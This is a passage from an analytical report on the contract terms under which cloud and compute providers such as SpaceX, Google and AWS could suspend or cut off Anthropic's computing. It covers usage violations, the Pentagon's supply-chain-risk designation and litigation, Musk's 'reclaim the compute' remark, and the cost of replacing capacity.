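|---|---|---|
| No reason given | Yes, on 90 days' notice from January and March 2027 (disclosed) | Probably not during the term (inferred) |
| Forbidden use | Unknown, though Elon Musk has claimed a right to act on harmful conduct | Probably, after a warning and time to cure (inferred) |
| Security emergency | Probably, by immediate suspension (inferred) | Probably, by immediate suspension (inferred) |
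| Non-payment | Yes, probably after notice (inferred) | Yes, probably after notice (inferred) |
| Insolvency | Bankruptcy law restricts it (inferred) | Bankruptcy law restricts it (inferred) |
| Binding government order | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Government request | Unknown, but SpaceX could use its 90-day right instead | Unknown |
| Change of control | Unknown | Unknown |
| Non-renewal | Terms end in 2029 (disclosed); renewal rights unknown | Terms end in 2033 or 2036 (disclosed); renewal rights unknown |

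### Violations, emergencies and unpaid bills

Anthropic can't keep its services free of forbidden use. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the company estimated that customers who had violated its usage policy brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of about $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

Those customers broke Anthropic's policy, but a cloud provider's acceptable use policy may permit some of what they did. With violations on this scale, though, some will almost certainly break both policies. AWS's standard terms hold a customer responsible for its end users, so under them AWS would nearly always have grounds to suspend Anthropic.

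A frontier developer therefore needs something like Snap's contract, which requires Google to warn Snap and give it time to fix the problem. Anthropic has committed about 60 times as much to Google as Snap did, so it probably obtained terms at least that protective.

Snap still had to accept immediate suspension in an emergency, which providers justify by the risk to their other customers. That argument is weaker at SpaceX's Colossus 1, where Anthropic rents the data centre's entire capacity. A sole tenant can reasonably ask its provider to suspend service only when there is a danger to the building or to outsiders.

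Non-payment is the reason for cutting off a customer that a provider is least likely to give up, but the provider also has milder remedies. AWS's standard agreement lets it charge 1.5 per cent a month on late payments, which could add $15 million to a $1 billion invoice paid a month late. American law generally stops a supplier from ending a contract solely because the customer has entered bankruptcy, though the customer must pay for what it uses afterwards.

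### A new owner

Planet Labs and Block.one both gave Google the right to end their agreements if control of the company changed. Whether Anthropic's suppliers have a similar right is unknown. If they do, Anthropic's planned stock market flotation is unlikely to trigger it unless the clause is unusually broad, because a flotation doesn't normally give one buyer control.

Neither Google nor Amazon can easily become the new owner. Zinner reports that their agreements limit Google to 14.99 per cent of Anthropic and Amazon to 12 per cent. However, each investor can waive its own limit. If Google took control of Anthropic, Amazon would have an obvious reason to want an exit.

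AWS's standard agreement has no change-of-control clause, but it forbids customers to transfer the contract without AWS's consent, which could matter if a merger moved the contract to a different company. AWS can transfer the contract to a buyer of its business without asking the customer. A frontier AI company should ask for a right to leave in that case, since the buyer might be a rival developer.

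### The Pentagon's demand

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, because it objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. He wrote on X that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

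Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, and renting servers to Anthropic is commercial activity, so Hegseth's post, read literally, required them to cut Anthropic off that day. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the legal basis for such a broad ban was unclear.

Under AWS's standard terms, the post might have justified immediate termination, because AWS may act on a government request alone. Anthropic could have replied that a post addressed to every military contractor isn't a request to AWS. Google would have had less discretion under its standard terms, which require a reasonable belief that continuing the service would break the law.

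Google, AWS and Microsoft said that Claude would remain available outside defence work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Microsoft's lawyers had reviewed the Pentagon's designation and concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to everyone except the department.

Those statements were about selling Claude, not renting computers to Anthropic. The companies' later deals are better evidence about renting. In March, Google agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic's current spending commitments to Google and Amazon began in April and May. SpaceX, which launches military satellites, signed its first contracts with Anthropic in May. None of these companies seems to have believed the designation barred it from supplying Anthropic.

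Microsoft, which had products built on Claude, also asked a federal judge in San Francisco to block the designation temporarily. It argued that the designation imposed "substantial and wide-ranging costs and risks" on contractors that build products on Anthropic's models, GeekWire reported. The weapons maker Lockheed Martin instead said it would follow the government's direction and look to other AI providers. It expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single provider, according to Fortune (2026).

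The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation. The judges described its effect on the department's own work, including the use of Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

Two courts have since reached different results on parallel designations under different laws. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes that designation as a decision to exclude Claude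 from the department's supply chain. It therefore concerns the Pentagon's purchases, not whether Anthropic may rent cloud computing.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood when Morse wrote on 20 November.

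Anthropic's suppliers thus kept serving it despite a public demand with doubtful legal backing. They would have far less choice under a binding order. The Pentagon could also pressure a supplier without using any clause in Anthropic's contracts. If Anthropic is right about how far the ruling goes, the department could threaten to designate a cloud provider too. Amazon would then have to weigh its military business against Anthropic's $110 billion.

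The government has also banned a particular model, Claude Fable 5, though Trump had lifted the ban by 1 July, according to The Information's *Trump Lifts Claude Fable 5 Ban, Anthropic Preps Agent in Microsoft Teams* (2026). Depending on its wording, such a ban might require a provider to stop running one model while the developer's other work continues.

### Musk's right to "reclaim the compute"

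After SpaceX and Anthropic announced the Colossus deal in May, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Neither company's prospectus describes this right. The press release didn't mention it, and it is unclear whether the contract does, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*. The programmer Simon Willison observed in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) that Musk himself would presumably decide what counts as harm.

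The disclosed terms don't settle how much power SpaceX has to cut off Anthropic. Anthropic describes the first periods of the SpaceX agreements as "non-cancelable" in its prospectus. If there are no exceptions, SpaceX can't terminate over Claude's conduct before January 2027, though it might still be able to suspend the service. Once SpaceX can terminate on notice without a reason, a conduct clause would only let it act faster.

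If the original contract has no such clause, Musk's post didn't add one. The contract dates from 3 May, before the post, and one side can't normally amend a signed contract by writing on X.

Musk's reassurances have the same weakness. On 28 May he wrote that SpaceX wouldn't leave Anthropic "hanging" and would provide "a reasonable off-ramp", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic's $45B AI Compute Deal*. In July someone on X suggested he could kill Anthropic by cutting off its computing. "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly," he replied, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic could quote these posts in a lawsuit, but a court probably wouldn't treat them as giving up a written right to leave on 90 days' notice.

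SpaceX is more likely to leave because it needs the computing itself, which was Musk's stated reason for wanting a short contract, than because of Claude's conduct. When people suggested in November that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he thought the opposite might happen, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (凤凰网, 2026).

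### Suspending a developer over a dangerous model

No public contract expressly lets a cloud provider suspend a developer because its model is dangerous, but AWS's standard terms might allow it. AWS may suspend a customer if AWS reasonably determines that the customer's use of the services "poses a security risk" to any third party or could expose someone to liability. That might cover a developer that uses AWS to train a model that can break into hospital computers, even if the developer hasn't released it.

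The developer would argue that an unreleased model hasn't put anyone at risk. This is a fair answer to the first ground, which requires an actual risk, though AWS could reply that someone might steal the model. The argument is weak against the second ground, which requires only possible liability.

AWS would also need evidence, and its contract limits how it can gather that evidence. Under section 1.4, AWS may access a customer's content only as necessary to maintain or provide the services, or to comply with the law. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, almost certainly count as content. AWS couldn't simply run its own tests on them, so it would have to rely on the developer's published safety tests, outside researchers or a government's warning.

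It is unknown whether Anthropic's negotiated contracts keep these grounds. A developer has good reason to resist them, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft also build AI models and would be judging a competitor's model. A fairer clause would name an outside evaluator, give the developer time to respond and let the provider stop only the dangerous model. But the provider might not want such a clause, because if it had an express power to stop a dangerous model and didn't use it, people would blame it for any harm the model caused.

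### What a cutoff would cost the provider

SpaceX would lose a lot of money by cutting off Anthropic. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its revenue from these rentals. Once SpaceX is delivering all the computing under contract, Anthropic's fees come to about $37 billion a year. In May the analyst Antoine Chkaiban estimated that SpaceX's own AI assistant, Grok, earned less than $1 billion a year, Roytburg reported.

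Colossus 1 also seems poorly suited to Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. SpaceX would probably rent the site to someone else rather than take it back for Grok.

The cost of idle chips is a weaker restraint, at least during a shortage. If SpaceX needed two months to find a new tenant, it would lose about $6.2 billion in fees. If the new tenant paid twice Anthropic's price, SpaceX would recover that loss in another two months.

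SpaceX could also use the threat of a cutoff to raise the price Anthropic pays. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could cancel the agreements and offer new ones at two to three times the price, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Musk replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if computing became plentiful and cheap.

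Musk is right that either side can leave, but a shortage would favour SpaceX. Palihapitiya's figures look too high for the whole contract. Twice the current price would be about $74 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual revenue of about $68 billion at its third-quarter rate.

His argument also assumes that newly elected state governors will slow the construction of data centres. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a pause on approvals. A pause there would make existing machines more valuable, but it could also delay SpaceX's building in the state and give the company more reason to reclaim Colossus. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September. If it adds about 10 gigawatts in 2027, as Musk expects, it will have much less need to reclaim anything.

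Google, Amazon and Microsoft have stronger reasons to keep Anthropic running, because all three own shares in it and sell Claude to their own customers. If Amazon shut down the machines that run Claude for its customers, it would cut off a product it sells.

Anthropic's financing also gives other companies a financial interest in keeping it supplied. A separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic lost another supplier and could no longer pay its rent as a result, Broadcom could owe a very large sum.

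But these links can also make a cutoff worse. Zinner reports that Google's promised $20 billion of further funding depends partly on conditions under certain compute agreements with third parties. Depending on those conditions, losing one supplier might also reduce Anthropic's funding from Google.

Concern for its reputation probably restrains SpaceX as well. Its contracts with Google and the AI developer Reflection AI have similar exit clauses. If it treated Anthropic harshly, both companies would notice, and future tenants would ask for longer terms or lower prices. In May the investor Gene Munster estimated an 80 per cent chance that the Anthropic deal would still exist in two years. He attributed the remaining risk mainly to Musk, who "can change his mind".

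### Ninety days to replace a data centre

At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, so it would pay about $9.3 billion in fees during a 90-day notice period covering both agreements. At the original price of $1.25 billion a month, it would have paid about $3.75 billion. Anthropic would have to find other machines in that time. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic another $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reworked systems and slower service. That estimate predates the October expansion of the deal, so a move would probably cost more now.

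Anthropic has the cash for new capacity, but 90 days' notice leaves very little time to bring it online. In July 2026 the data-centre company TeraWulf filed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. Cape Fear Advisors counts the lease among Anthropic's arrangements. TeraWulf will deliver the capacity across 2027 and 2028. If it delivers at an even pace, it will reach 300 megawatts, roughly the size of Colossus 1, around the end of June 2028. That is almost two years after the filing, about eight times the notice period.

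Renting a finished data centre is much faster. In May, Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a site with more than 300 megawatts of capacity, and SpaceX was due to hand it over within the month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could therefore replace a site of that size within 90 days if another company had one standing empty, which is unlikely in a shortage.

Anthropic's other suppliers would limit the damage if one cloud provider cut it off. An analyst told Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it rents from several companies. The analyst added that contracted capacity isn't the same as capacity that is powered, permitted and running.

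SpaceX supplies a large share of Anthropic's computing. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, about half of it on short-term computing. The two companies' figures suggest that nearly all of this short-term computing came from SpaceX. If so, SpaceX received about half the money but supplied less than half the capacity, because short-term computing costs more.

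Losing that much wouldn't shut Claude down, but Anthropic would have to ration its remaining computing capacity. Before the Colossus deal, it responded to a surge in demand by imposing usage limits, which frustrated customers. After a cutoff it would have to tighten those limits again, delay the training of new models, or both.
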